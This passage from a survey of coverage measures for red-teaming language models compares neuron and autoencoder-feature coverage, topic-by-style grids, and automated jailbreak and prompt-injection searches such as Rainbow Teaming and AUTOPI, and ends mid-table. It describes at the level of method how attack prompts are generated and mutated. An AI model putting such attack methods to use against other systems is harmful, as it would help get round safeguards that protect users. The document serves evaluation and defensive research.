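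Ren and colleagues think the loop amplifies a weak signal by repeatedly keeping the texts that cause new internal behavior. But at least part of the gain could come from repeated alteration alone. The guided search altered its saved texts again, while the unguided one seems to have altered only the originals. A text altered several times is more likely to confuse a model, whatever the reason for keeping it. Its meaning is also more likely to have changed, in which case the model's new answer might be right. A search that kept the same number of texts at random would be a better comparison.

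The errors in this study were mostly wrong labels from fairly small models, the newest from 2023. The results may differ for harmful replies from a current chatbot, and the researchers leave deliberate attacks such as prompt injection to future work.

### Unusual prompts activate different neurons

Zhou and colleagues studied deliberate attacks two years earlier, and their results seem much more encouraging. They ran 1,500 ordinary queries through four models and measured neuron coverage at the last token of each query. Then they added 500 more queries of various kinds. The table gives the average increase relative to the original coverage. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, and the MLP layers between them process each token separately.

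| Queries added | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 paraphrases of ordinary queries | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 500 plainly harmful requests | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 adversarial queries | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In the attention layers, adversarial queries added almost five times as much coverage as paraphrases. On Llama-2, they raised coverage from 51% of neurons to about 61%. This is good evidence that ordinary and adversarial queries activate different neurons, but weaker evidence that coverage detects failures.

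The largest increase, 24%, was in Pythia, a model without safety training. Pythia had no learned refusals for adversarial queries to get around, so something else about the text must have activated the new neurons. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates or more varied replies may be responsible in such models. The experiment did not test this with 500 equally odd but harmless prompts. When Ren and colleagues compared texts that caused errors with similarly altered texts that did not, nearly all of the difference disappeared.

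Coverage probably responded to unfamiliar text in both studies. A red team could therefore use it to detect when its prompts have become repetitive. But if the team paid testers by neuron coverage, it would also pay them for strange formatting.

Another measure in the 2024 study was too detailed to be useful for this purpose. It counted each new combination of the most active neurons, one from each layer. In Llama-2's attention layers, 1,500 ordinary queries produced 1,500 combinations. Adding either 500 paraphrases or 500 adversarial queries raised the total by 33%, about the same increase as counting prompts would give.

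### Features that a person can read

Even if neuron coverage predicted failures perfectly, a tester who learned that neuron D was inactive still wouldn't know what to type. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so giving each one a name doesn't solve the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes a model's activity in terms of patterns that are easier to name:

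1. The model processes a large amount of text, and researchers record the activations at one of its layers. For each token, this gives a list of numbers, *x*.
2. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every number is zero. Each position in *z* is called a feature.
3. It then uses *z* to calculate an approximation of the original list, *x̂*.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*Σ|*z*ᵢ|. The first part penalizes a poor approximation and the second penalizes using many features at once. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them.
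5. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one feature that responded to questions about burglary, another that responded to requests for help with cheating in exams, and a third that responded to the word "According". A tester who learns that no prompt has activated the exam feature can immediately start writing prompts to activate it.

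Li and colleagues used features to find gaps in training data. They ran a large reference collection of texts through a model, noted which features the texts activated, and had a language model pick out those relevant to the task. Feature coverage is the share of these relevant features that a smaller data set also activates. If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the data set activates 150 of them, coverage is 75% and the other 50 are labeled gaps to fill.

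To fill a gap, a language model writes a few texts based on the feature's label. The autoencoder measures how strongly each text activates the feature. The language model is then given a strong example and a weak one, and writes more. Only texts that activate the feature strongly enough go into the new data set.

On a test of detecting toxic messages, the resulting data raised the model's score from 39.0 to 62.6 out of 100, while the best of seven other methods for generating data reached 58.8. For following instructions, 2,000 examples did about as well as a rival set of 300,000. Feature coverage correlated with performance at detecting toxicity at 0.95. Performance also rose as the researchers filled more of the gaps, even when they kept the number of examples at 200, so the gains didn't come just from having more data.

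This is the closest equivalent so far to the ranked list of compartments that an analyst uses to help a stuck fuzzer. But the experiment concerned training, where an example of something a model hasn't learned is valuable in itself. Li and colleagues didn't test whether prompts aimed at missing features expose more failures than other prompts do. Their total also depends on the reference collection and on what a language model classifies as relevant. A risk absent from the collection would be missing from the total, just as the DjVu library was missing from Poppler's coverage report.

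A more modest use of coverage is to compare sets of prompts. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses the features that a benchmark activates as an indication of what it tests. If a small part of the benchmark already activates nearly all of those features, most of the remaining questions are probably redundant. If two benchmarks activate nearly the same features, they are probably testing the same abilities. A red team could compare the prompts from two groups of contractors in this way before paying anyone to judge the replies.

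### How many features a set of prompts activates

Feature coverage can be very high before any red-teaming begins. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2026) reports the share of features that a reference set of 200 short Wikipedia passages activated in several models.

| Model | Features in the autoencoder | Share activated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 97% |
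| GPT-2 | 32,000 | 72% |
| GPT-2 | 128,000 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65,000 | 35% |
| Pythia-70M | 32,000 | 26–36% |

A red team that measured its coverage of Gemma 2 with this autoencoder could reach 97% coverage by pasting in an encyclopedia. A feature usually counts as active if it responds to any one token, so a passing mention of burglary may be enough to cover a burglary feature. Restricting the list to features connected with a particular risk would help, and so would requiring more than one prompt for each feature. Joshi and colleagues ignored any feature activated by fewer than 20 of their reference passages, because they couldn't judge from so few what it responded to.

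The two GPT-2 rows show how much the percentage depends on the size of the autoencoder. The larger autoencoder has lower coverage, but about 50,000 of its features are active (39% of 128,000), more than twice the roughly 23,000 in the smaller one.

More prompts don't always fill the remaining gaps. In autoencoders trained on a model's earliest layer, coverage passed 99% with between 8,000 and 16,000 prompts (the paper gives both figures). Coverage stayed lower in deeper layers, where some features are very rare and others may be dead, meaning they never activate. An expert could waste time trying to reach a dead feature. Compartment analysis in fuzzing has a similar weakness, because it can't guarantee that a block of code is reachable.

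### Inactive features and changing lists

A feature can also stay inactive when a prompt matches its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

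The new texts that failed to activate a feature don't seem to have been poor imitations. People who compared texts with the feature's known examples rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from those examples, against 83% of texts that had activated the feature. The 82 features are only about 6% of the total, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four-fifths of their original sample because those features were too rare or didn't respond to short extracts. Red teams are often interested in rare subjects, so they could see more misses.

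One known reason a feature can fail to respond to its own subject is that a more specific feature responds instead. A "math" feature may stay inactive on a page of algebra because an "algebra" feature has responded, and a coverage chart would then show math as untested. Larger autoencoders have more specific features, and Tian and colleagues found that these features respond less reliably on average. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

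The list of features can change from one autoencoder to the next. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Gemma 2 with different amounts of data, then looked for each feature's closest match in one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2.2% of the features had a close match after training on 5 million tokens, rising to 28.9% after 50 million. With a different autoencoder design, the figures were 28.4% and 47.3%.

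By a looser standard, most of the features had a counterpart even with 5 million tokens of training data, but some of these pairs had little in common. One feature responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and computer code. The autoencoders trained on less data were still often almost as good at reproducing the model's activity, so a tester couldn't tell from their overall performance that their features were so different.

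This experiment varied the amount of data, but chance alone can also change the list. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found substantially different features when they trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. They also cite later work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features carry little information and fall into groups that do reappear. A coverage measure based on groups might therefore be steadier.

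Two compilers might produce a few different edges, but most of the list stays the same. A red team can avoid some of the trouble by sticking with one autoencoder, so that the same prompt activates the same features each time. This makes the record repeatable, though not every empty entry is a real gap in testing. The record is also tied to one version of the model. After a major update, the team would probably need a new autoencoder, and feature 17,612 in the old record might have no equivalent, whereas a written label such as "cheating in exams" would still make sense.

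### Usefulness to human red-teamers

The table compares neurons and features on the five properties that a substitute for edge coverage needs.

| Property | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to compute | Mostly | Yes, once someone has trained and labeled the autoencoder |
| Stable under rewording | Fairly, with a simple threshold | Usually, but some features miss close paraphrases |
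| Predicts failures | Barely | Not yet tested directly |
| Means something to a person | No | Often |
| Hard to inflate | No | No, unless the team limits the list and requires repeated tests |

Computing time matters less for human testers than for a fuzzer. Ren and colleagues needed about four and a half minutes to guide the search with all three measures for the 10,000 classification texts, and a little over two hours for translation and summarization. A team that writes a few hundred prompts a day would hardly notice the delay. Storage could be a bigger problem, since Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to keep the internal activity from 8,000 queries. A coverage record can be much smaller, because it needs only a yes or no for each unit.

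Features are better for directing people, mainly because of their labels. Their most promising use is to suggest ideas to testers. A team could list the risk-related features that its prompts have rarely activated, have someone remove the ones that make no sense, and give the rest to testers. It would then have to check whether these suggestions uncovered more failures than the testers' own ideas.

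Many red teams can't take either measurement themselves, because both require access to the model's activations. Ren and colleagues could study only open models for this reason. An outside tester who uses a commercial model through a website or an API normally sees only the text it returns. The developer could run the tester's prompts through its own autoencoder and send back a list of neglected subjects in plain words, without handing over the model.

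Without the developer's help, testers could run their prompts through an open model and use its features as a stand-in for the commercial model's. Li and colleagues found some support for this in their work on training data. When they trained Alibaba's Qwen2, data based on features from Meta's Llama 3.1 gave scores 1.6 to 5.1 points higher than data based on Qwen2's own features. Both are small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a large commercial model may have less in common with either. Testers could still use an open model to find out that a thousand prompts are much alike, but they would need the commercial model's replies to learn whether it failed on the neglected subjects.

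## Coverage measured over topics, styles and behaviours

Testers who can't see inside a model can still sort prompts and replies, for example by subject, style of request, language or the kind of harm in the reply. This requires only the text, and the gaps it reveals are easy to understand. But two reasonable ways of choosing the categories can lead to opposite conclusions about which team has tested more.

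### Two test suites on one grid

Suppose a red team draws a grid of 100 cells, with 10 topics and 10 styles. Suite A tests every topic in the same style, such as blunt questions. Suite B tests 4 topics in all 10 styles. Suite C tests every topic once, using a different style each time.

| Suite | Prompts | Topics covered | Styles covered | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
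| B | 40 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| C | 10 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A covers 100% of topics and B covers 40%, but B covers 40% of cells and A covers only 10%. A manager who saw only one of these measures would choose A if it was topics and B if it was cells.

The percentages also show how likely each suite is to catch different kinds of failure. Suppose the model fails on one topic in every style, and that topic is equally likely to be any of the ten. A is certain to find the failure, while B has a 40% chance. If the model instead fails in one style on every topic, B is certain to find the failure and A has a 10% chance. If it fails only on a single combination of topic and style, A has a 10% chance and B has a 40% chance. Whether to count topics or cells therefore depends on which kind of failure the testers expect.

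B also needs four times as many prompts. A and C both use ten, but C is the better choice because it covers every topic and every style. A team that recorded only topics would see no difference between A and C.

### Written lists of risks

Most red teams start with a list that somebody has already written, such as a company's safety policies. *Jailbreak-Zero* turns a list of this kind into a formula. With *P* policies and *L* languages,

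coverage = (1 / *PL*) × Σ [*x*(*p*, *l*) > *N*]

The sum runs over every pair of a policy *p* and a language *l*, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With 14 policies and 8 languages, there are 112 pairs, or cells. The attacking model writes 10,000 prompts for each cell, *x* is the number of different prompts that succeed, and *N* is 1,000. Two prompts count as different if the similarity of their word pairs is below one third. A cell is covered if the successful prompts, not counting near-duplicates, make up more than 10% of the 10,000 written.

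A model that gave harmful replies to 900 different prompts in every cell would score 0%, and one that did so for 1,001 would score 100%. The formula measures how many areas are easy to break, which is useful to a developer. It is almost useless for directing testers, because a cell with 900 known failures and a cell that nobody has tested both count as zero. A red team needs at least the number of attempts and the number of failures for each cell.

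The formula also doesn't measure whether the attacker relies on a single trick. *Jailbreak-Zero* therefore adds a diversity score, calculated by grouping up to 1,000 successful prompts from each cell by meaning and counting the topics. A third score measures how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. When computing time is fixed, raising one score often lowers another.

Lists often have several levels, and measured coverage depends on which level is used. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tests AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent reads. Its taxonomy has 6 classes of technique, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis count an entry as covered if at least one attack of that kind succeeds. In their main experiment, the same successful attacks covered 100%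 of the classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques.

### Letting software fill the grid

Quality-diversity search keeps the strongest example found in each cell of a grid, rather than only the strongest overall. Its best-known version, MAP-Elites, dates from 2015. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use this kind of search for attacks on language models. Its main grid had ten risk categories and ten attack styles.

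1. A language model writes some starting prompts, and the program files them in the grid.
2. The program picks a saved prompt at random and a different cell to aim for. It favors cells whose current prompts score poorly.
3. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, first changing the risk and then the style.
4. If the new prompt is too similar to the old one, the program throws it away. About 24% of the rewritten prompts went this way.
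5. The model under test answers the new prompt. Another model, the judge, compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell and decides which is less safe.
6. The winner keeps the cell, and the program returns to step 2.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% did so from two less guarded models.

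The search reuses saved prompts as starting points, as a fuzzer does with the inputs in its corpus, because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only a small change to work for another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by running a version that ignored its saved prompts, which did worse. In a separate test, which aimed to make the model answer trivia questions wrongly, the full method filled 97% of the grid and the version without saved prompts filled 90%.

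A full grid doesn't guarantee a hundred different attacks, though. The program puts each prompt in the cell it was meant to fill. One of the two automatic measures of success checks that the reply fits the intended risk, but neither checks the style. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter in step 4, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, and a standard measure of how alike the prompts were rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had begun copying its best prompts from cell to cell, and in the extreme case one prompt could fill all hundred cells.

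*AUTOPI* measures how often attacks match their intended labels. Damianakis and Psounis took 132 successful attacks, each written by a language model told to use a specific sub-technique, and had another model label the finished text without seeing the instruction. The labels matched the instruction for 73% of the attacks at the level of sub-techniques, 78% for techniques and 85% for classes. Some of the mismatches are probably labeling errors. Even so, a coverage record should classify each prompt by its finished text rather than its intended label, including prompts from human testers who were assigned a cell.

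The judge's mistakes also carry over into the grid. In a cybersecurity test, the automatic judge marked all 100 cells as malicious for each of four models, but human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of the prompts.

Keeping a single prompt in each cell hides how many others would have worked there. *RainbowPlus* (2025) instead keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, so the grid can show whether a cell contains one isolated failure or dozens.

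### Maps of three models

Munshi and colleagues built their grid of 625 cells from two scales instead of named categories. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for indirectness and for claimed authority, and the grid divides each scale into 25 steps. The program places each prompt by its scores, so the placement doesn't depend on the label the prompt was intended to have.

Each search began with 100 varied prompts and made 15,000 changes. Half of the changes were meant to move a prompt along one of the two scales, and the rest included rewording it, swapping names and combining it with another prompt. For each cell, the search kept the prompt whose reply the judges rated most harmful, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a failure.

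| Model | Cells filled | Cells with a failure | Average rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 227 (36%) | 146 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

(The paper's summary gives 63% as the highest share of cells filled, which overlooks GPT-5-Mini.)

Llama-3-8B failed almost everywhere. The failures of gpt-oss-20b clustered among direct requests with low to moderate authority and at the very top of the authority scale, with safe cells scattered among them. The gpt-oss-20b map is the most useful of the three for deciding where to send a tester, because there is no reason to prefer one cell to another when a model fails everywhere or nowhere.

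The number of filled cells is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on the search, as PAIR's fuller grid for gpt-oss-20b showed. Munshi and colleagues describe the area of indirect requests on the gpt-oss-20b map as largely unexplored or safe, and a tester would want to know which. Their settings include a minimum rating of 0.05 for empty cells. If a prompt has to reach that rating to enter an empty cell, areas where the model behaves perfectly will stay blank and look untested. A map for human testers should show untested and safe areas in different colors.

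The ceiling for GPT-5-Mini may mean only that the judges never voted "unsafe". Munshi and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a qualitatively stronger kind of safety training, but their settings appear to weight the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their confidence scores equally. If so, a reply that both judges vote safe can't be rated above 0.50, whatever their confidence. One of the other attack methods also stopped at exactly 0.50 against gpt-oss-20b, a model that other methods broke easily. A lack of "unsafe" votes is still a good result for GPT-5-Mini, but the average of 0.47 doesn't show that its replies were moderately harmful.

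Maps can also show the effect of a fix if people count the cells that contain failures. Munshi and colleagues put three filters in front of Llama-3-8B, one of which rewrote incoming prompts according to a set of principles. That filter reduced the number of cells with failures from 370 to about 107, because the share of the grid that was filled dropped from 63% to 19%. The percentage of filled cells that contained a failure only fell from 93.9% to 91.5%, so the filter looks ineffective by that measure. The researchers stress that the weak areas persist, which is true, but a developer might still value a 70% reduction.

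They also ran shorter searches of 3,000 tries on five other models from three companies. All five models failed in 28 cells. A red team with a new model and no results of its own could reasonably start with cells like these.

### Distances instead of cells

A grid requires every prompt to be assigned to a predefined category. The alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces for a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Each prompt becomes a point, and a tester can look for crowded and empty areas without naming categories first. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated.

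What counts as similar depends on the model that makes the embedding. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, looked at attackers that had learned to vary their words and sentences, and found that they could still be stuck on one subject. One wrote mostly about hackers and another mostly about assassins. Ding and colleagues therefore took their embeddings from Llama Guard, a model trained to sort harmful requests by type. They define the topic diversity of a prompt *p* as

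*D*(*p*) = 1 − (1/*k*) × Σ cos(*e*(*p*), *e*(*q*))

Here *e* is the embedding of a prompt together with its reply, and the sum runs over the *k* prompts *q* closest to *p*. A prompt scores near zero if it has close neighbors on the same topic, however differently they are worded.

They checked the measure on two kinds of prompt collection, with three examples of each.

| Collection | Sentence diversity | Topic diversity |
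|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.21–0.27 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Many templates, one topic | 0.26–0.50 | 0.03–0.05 |

The single-topic collections mostly rank as more varied under an ordinary sentence embedding, but the topic embedding reverses the ranking. The two-suite problem therefore arises even without a grid. The result also depends on which safety model supplies the embeddings. With two alternatives to Llama Guard, the scores for the two kinds of collection overlapped, so embeddings from those models would have been poor for distinguishing a new topic from a new template.

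Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, offer a way to turn all the similarities in a collection into one readable number. For *n* prompts, put the similarity of every pair in an *n* × *n* table, divide it by *n*, and find its eigenvalues *λ*₁ to *λ*ₙ, which are numbers that summarize how the table's contents are spread. They always add up to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

The result is the effective number of different prompts. Two unrelated prompts score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. Friedman and Dieng point out that counting cells in a grid requires choosing a cell size. Their score avoids that choice but still requires choosing a similarity measure.

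Unlike coverage, the Vendi score can fall when a team adds prompts. Four unrelated prompts score 4. If the team then adds 96 copies of the first prompt, the score drops to about 1.2, even though the set still covers everything it did before. A falling score is a good warning that testers have started to repeat themselves, but it shouldn't be reported as a fall in coverage. The score also has no reference list, so testers can't use it to identify what is missing.

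"Diversity" can mean at least three things. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). They tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items, changing one of the three at a time. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several others on all three. Graph entropy did best overall, and disparity was the hardest to detect. For a red team, variety is the closest of the three to coverage, so a single diversity score is a poor substitute for a count of topics when topic labels are available.

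### Writing prompts for the empty parts of a map

Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but software can project them onto a two-dimensional map. In *MapExplorer*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for about 39,000 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful replies from language models. They had GPT-4o summarize each tester's strategy in up to three sentences, then mapped the embeddings of these summaries. When a user clicks on an empty spot, the program looks up the nearest strategies, and a language model writes a new one meant to fit there.

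That is very close to what a red team would want from a coverage map. To test it, Zhang and colleagues hid the text of 200 points, generated a strategy for each position, and measured how many of the individual statements in the generated and real texts supported each other. The best method scored 0.51 out of 1, lower than the 0.59 scored by copying the nearest existing strategy.

Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the points on the map are so close together that a neighbor is nearly always a good match. On maps of research papers, which are sparser, the generated text usually did somewhat better than a copy. The test was also harsh for this purpose because it scored text by its resemblance to a strategy that someone had already tried, and a red team would have no use for a copy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test truly unexplored positions. The score also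 doesn't measure whether a strategy works on a model.

Gaps on a flat map can also be misleading. Flattening distorts distances, so two neighbouring groups of prompts may appear far apart, with a blank area between them that matches no prompt anyone could write.

### Cells that can't be filled or aren't worth filling

The same problem occurs in grids, where some cells can be impossible to test. In a grid of prompt length against style, for example, it may be impossible to write an elaborate role-play in five words. If 20 of 100 cells are impossible and a team has tested 40, it has covered 40% of the grid but 50% of the cells it could test.

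The scoring method can also make some cells impossible to fill. If a judge rates prompts from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, it has 21 possible scores for 25 columns, so at least four columns must stay empty. With two such scales, no search could fill more than 441 of the 625 cells, or 71%. The scorer that Munshi and colleagues used can't have been that coarse, since their search filled 452 cells. But language models tend to favor round numbers, and on a fine grid the cells for the scores they rarely give will look like gaps in the search.

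Other cells are possible but harmless, because nothing bad can happen there or because the style makes failure less likely. In the *AUTOPI* experiment, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques never appeared in a successful attack. Some of them may not work. Others came late in a fixed order, and the program moved on to the next scenario as soon as an attack succeeded, so they had fewer chances to be tried. It would help to label every cell as untested, tested without a failure, failed, or impossible.

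### Failures that the grid leaves out

A full grid can also leave out a dimension that matters. Suppose a team has covered all 100 cells of its grid using single prompts in English. If a colleague adds a third axis of ten languages, including English, the same tests cover only 10% of the cells. If someone then separates single prompts from long conversations, coverage falls to 5%. The original grid would show 100% coverage even if the team had missed a failure that appears only in the twentieth message of a conversation in Welsh.

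Every published grid has limits of this kind. Munshi and colleagues tested only single messages, and they say that two scales lose information because failures probably vary in more ways. Damianakis and Psounis used one sub-technique at a time, although the typical real attack in an earlier collection combined three techniques. Adding axes soon makes the grid unmanageable, since the 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 possible pairs and 374,660 possible triples.

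Embeddings help a little, since a difference nobody listed can still place two prompts far apart. But they capture only the differences the embedding model has learned to represent, and *RedTopic* shows how much these can vary. An easier safeguard is to set aside failures that fit no cell well and add another axis to the grid if they accumulate.

### When one list writes the tests and marks them

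Suppose a team writes one prompt for each of the 50 items on its checklist, then reports 100% coverage. The figure shows that the team followed its instructions, but the prompts may still not differ in any way that affects how the model responds.

*AUTOPI* has this problem, because a language model writes an attack for every sub-technique in the taxonomy and the researchers then score coverage with the same taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis tested for it by comparing their method with three others designed for a high success rate, PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo. They ran all four against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, in up to 949 scenarios.

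First, instead of relying on the attackers' labels, they used three separate calls to a language model to label each successful attack from its text alone, with no information about which method had produced it. Next, they compared equal numbers of successes, since a method with more successes has more chances to add coverage. Finally, they measured variety without the taxonomy by replacing the goal of each attack with a placeholder, so that only the way of asking remained, and calculating the Vendi score of the embeddings.

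| Method | Scenarios broken at equal cost | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes | Vendi score, 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI | 43% | 31 of 34 | 22.9 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 57% | 22 of 34 | 20.4 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 62%, without the hardest group | 21 of 34 | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| CtH | 84% | 21 of 34 | 16.5 | 5.9 |

AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to about two and a half when the sample sizes are equal, and it disappears on the Vendi score. With a different embedding model, PIMiner scores higher, at 13.9 against less than 12 for AUTOPI.

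However, AUTOPI tries the same standard attack first in every scenario, and that attack produces about a quarter of its successes, whose near-identical texts lower its variety. When Damianakis and Psounis excluded the scenarios that the standard attack could break and compared 132 successes from each method, AUTOPI covered 26.0 techniques and PIMiner 20.8. AUTOPI also had the higher Vendi score with both embedding models (14.9 against 10.1 with the first). Its extra variety therefore seems real on the harder scenarios, although the comparison of 31 techniques with 22 exaggerates it.

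The results from smaller samples are less favorable to AUTOPI. On a second benchmark with 41 scenarios, the researchers could compare only eight successes per method, and AUTOPI covered 8.8 techniques to PIMiner's 16.9. They attribute this to PIMiner attacks typically combining about five techniques while AUTOPI attacks use one or two, a difference that matters most when there are few attacks to count. On the first benchmark, AUTOPI leads only from 60 successes upward. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, they report that AUTOPI covered 25% to 400% more classes than the other methods, but the counts were five classes against four, two and one, from at most six successful attacks each.

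*RedTopic* has a similar weakness. Ding and colleagues rewarded their attacker for topic diversity and then scored it on the same measure, where it beat competing methods by 50%. They also sorted the successful attacks into 12 standard hazard categories that the reward did not use. The attacks were spread more evenly across these categories than those of comparable methods, but the improvement was smaller, at 21%.

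A human red team can run the same kind of check with little effort. Someone who didn't write the prompts can sort them using a different set of categories, without seeing the original labels. If prompts from twenty cells fall into only three of these categories, the team has covered less than it thought.

### Whether coverage predicts later failures

In software, coverage helps predict which fuzzers will find bugs. None of these studies of language models tests whether the coverage of a set of prompts predicts the failures that other people find later.

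*Rainbow Teaming* reports an experiment in which a model passed almost all of a test that covered every cell of a grid, but still failed often under a new search. Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with successful attacks on Llama 2, retrained the model on prompts from 12 of them, and kept the other three as a test. The 300 test prompts covered every cell. Before retraining, 92% of them drew an unsafe reply, and afterward only 0.3% did. When the researchers ran their search again on the retrained model, the final attack success rate was 39%.

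Some gap was inevitable because only the new search could adapt to the retrained model. Still, the old prompts had already covered the cells where the new search found failures. A failed attack in a cell shows only that one prompt didn't work there at the time.

Google DeepMind's safety tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, suggest that broad searches don't fully explore individual techniques and so miss weaknesses. The model resisted attack in 60% of scenarios when the attacker was free to adapt, but in only 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to one kind of technique.

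There is better evidence that searching widely finds more kinds of failure within a single round of testing. Damianakis and Psounis also cite ASPIRE, a red-teaming system for AI agents. A version that only built on earlier successes broke its targets in 45.5% of cases and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A version that only explored succeeded less often, in 40.0% of cases, but found 81. As with *AUTOPI*, this count depends on the researchers' own categories.

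Work on training also suggests that variety helps. In one study that they cite, training a model on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. In another, resistance to new attacks improved as the same number of training examples covered more skills. But variety may help in training because it teaches a model a general lesson, whereas in testing it helps only if the new prompts expose failures.

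A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could build pairs of equal-sized prompt sets, one concentrated in a few cells and one spread over many, and run both on a dozen models. They would then give the models to new testers who hadn't seen the grid, and check which set had better predicted how often each model failed and in which cells. The sets would have to be equally difficult. Otherwise, a set with stronger prompts could predict failures better regardless of its coverage.

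## What happens when human red-teamers are told where to look

A map of untested areas is useful to a red team only if testers who follow it find failures they would otherwise have missed. Directions could stop testers from repeating each other's work, but could also discourage them from trying anything the map leaves out. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the large exercise that directed testers had no comparison group, and the experiments with comparison groups weren't quite red-teaming.

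### Where testers go when nobody directs them

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released an early large collection of attacks written by people. In it, 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. The crowdworkers saw a few example topics but otherwise chose their own.

About 50 of the workers produced 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The collection therefore mostly reflects the ideas of about 50 people. Most workers were paid a fixed amount for every five conversations, so they earned more by working quickly. Some tried few ideas, reusing a template that asked for insulting terms and changing only the target and the first letter.

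Reviewers later labeled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common labels, while self-harm and terrorism were much rarer. "Other" was also common, even though the reviewers had 20 labels to choose from. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious computer code, although the models' training data included Python programs. The collection also lacked a type of role-playing attack that Anthropic's staff had found in informal tests. The researchers could have suggested in the instructions that participants ask for malicious code, but they also wanted to encourage creativity and weren't sure how to balance it with more specific guidance.

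### Instructions assembled from parameters

At Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, gave testers much more specific directions. Their software wrote new instructions for each conversation by combining up to five parameters:

- a rule from a safety policy that the tester should try to make the model break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- a situation to imitate, such as looking up information or seeking entertainment
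- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes.

In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one proprietary model. The conversations took 1,614 hours, or about 12 minutes each, and judging the results took another 1,622 hours.

Combining parameters at random lets each conversation count toward several comparisons. Suppose a team has time for 900 conversations and wants to cover 15 demographic groups and three levels of pressure. That allows only 20 conversations for each combination, but 60 for each group and 300 for each level, so the team can use the same conversations to compare groups and to compare levels. Comparing individual combinations reliably takes far more conversations, because the number needed grows with the number of combinations.

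The combination of race and gender did significantly affect how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, although neither had a significant effect alone. For example, the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of color than about white men. A team that tested race and gender separately could have missed this effect.

The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the demographic groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The researchers normally needed judges from the group each conversation targeted, and they couldn't recruit enough from these three. A red team that wants to test a neglected area may likewise have to recruit people with the right background first.

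Weidinger and colleagues compared this spread with earlier exercises by taking up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources, mapping their embeddings together and dividing them into 20 clusters by subject. The sources were STAR, Anthropic's 2022 collection, a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged as unsatisfactory. The table gives each source's share of conversations in nine of the clusters.

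| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
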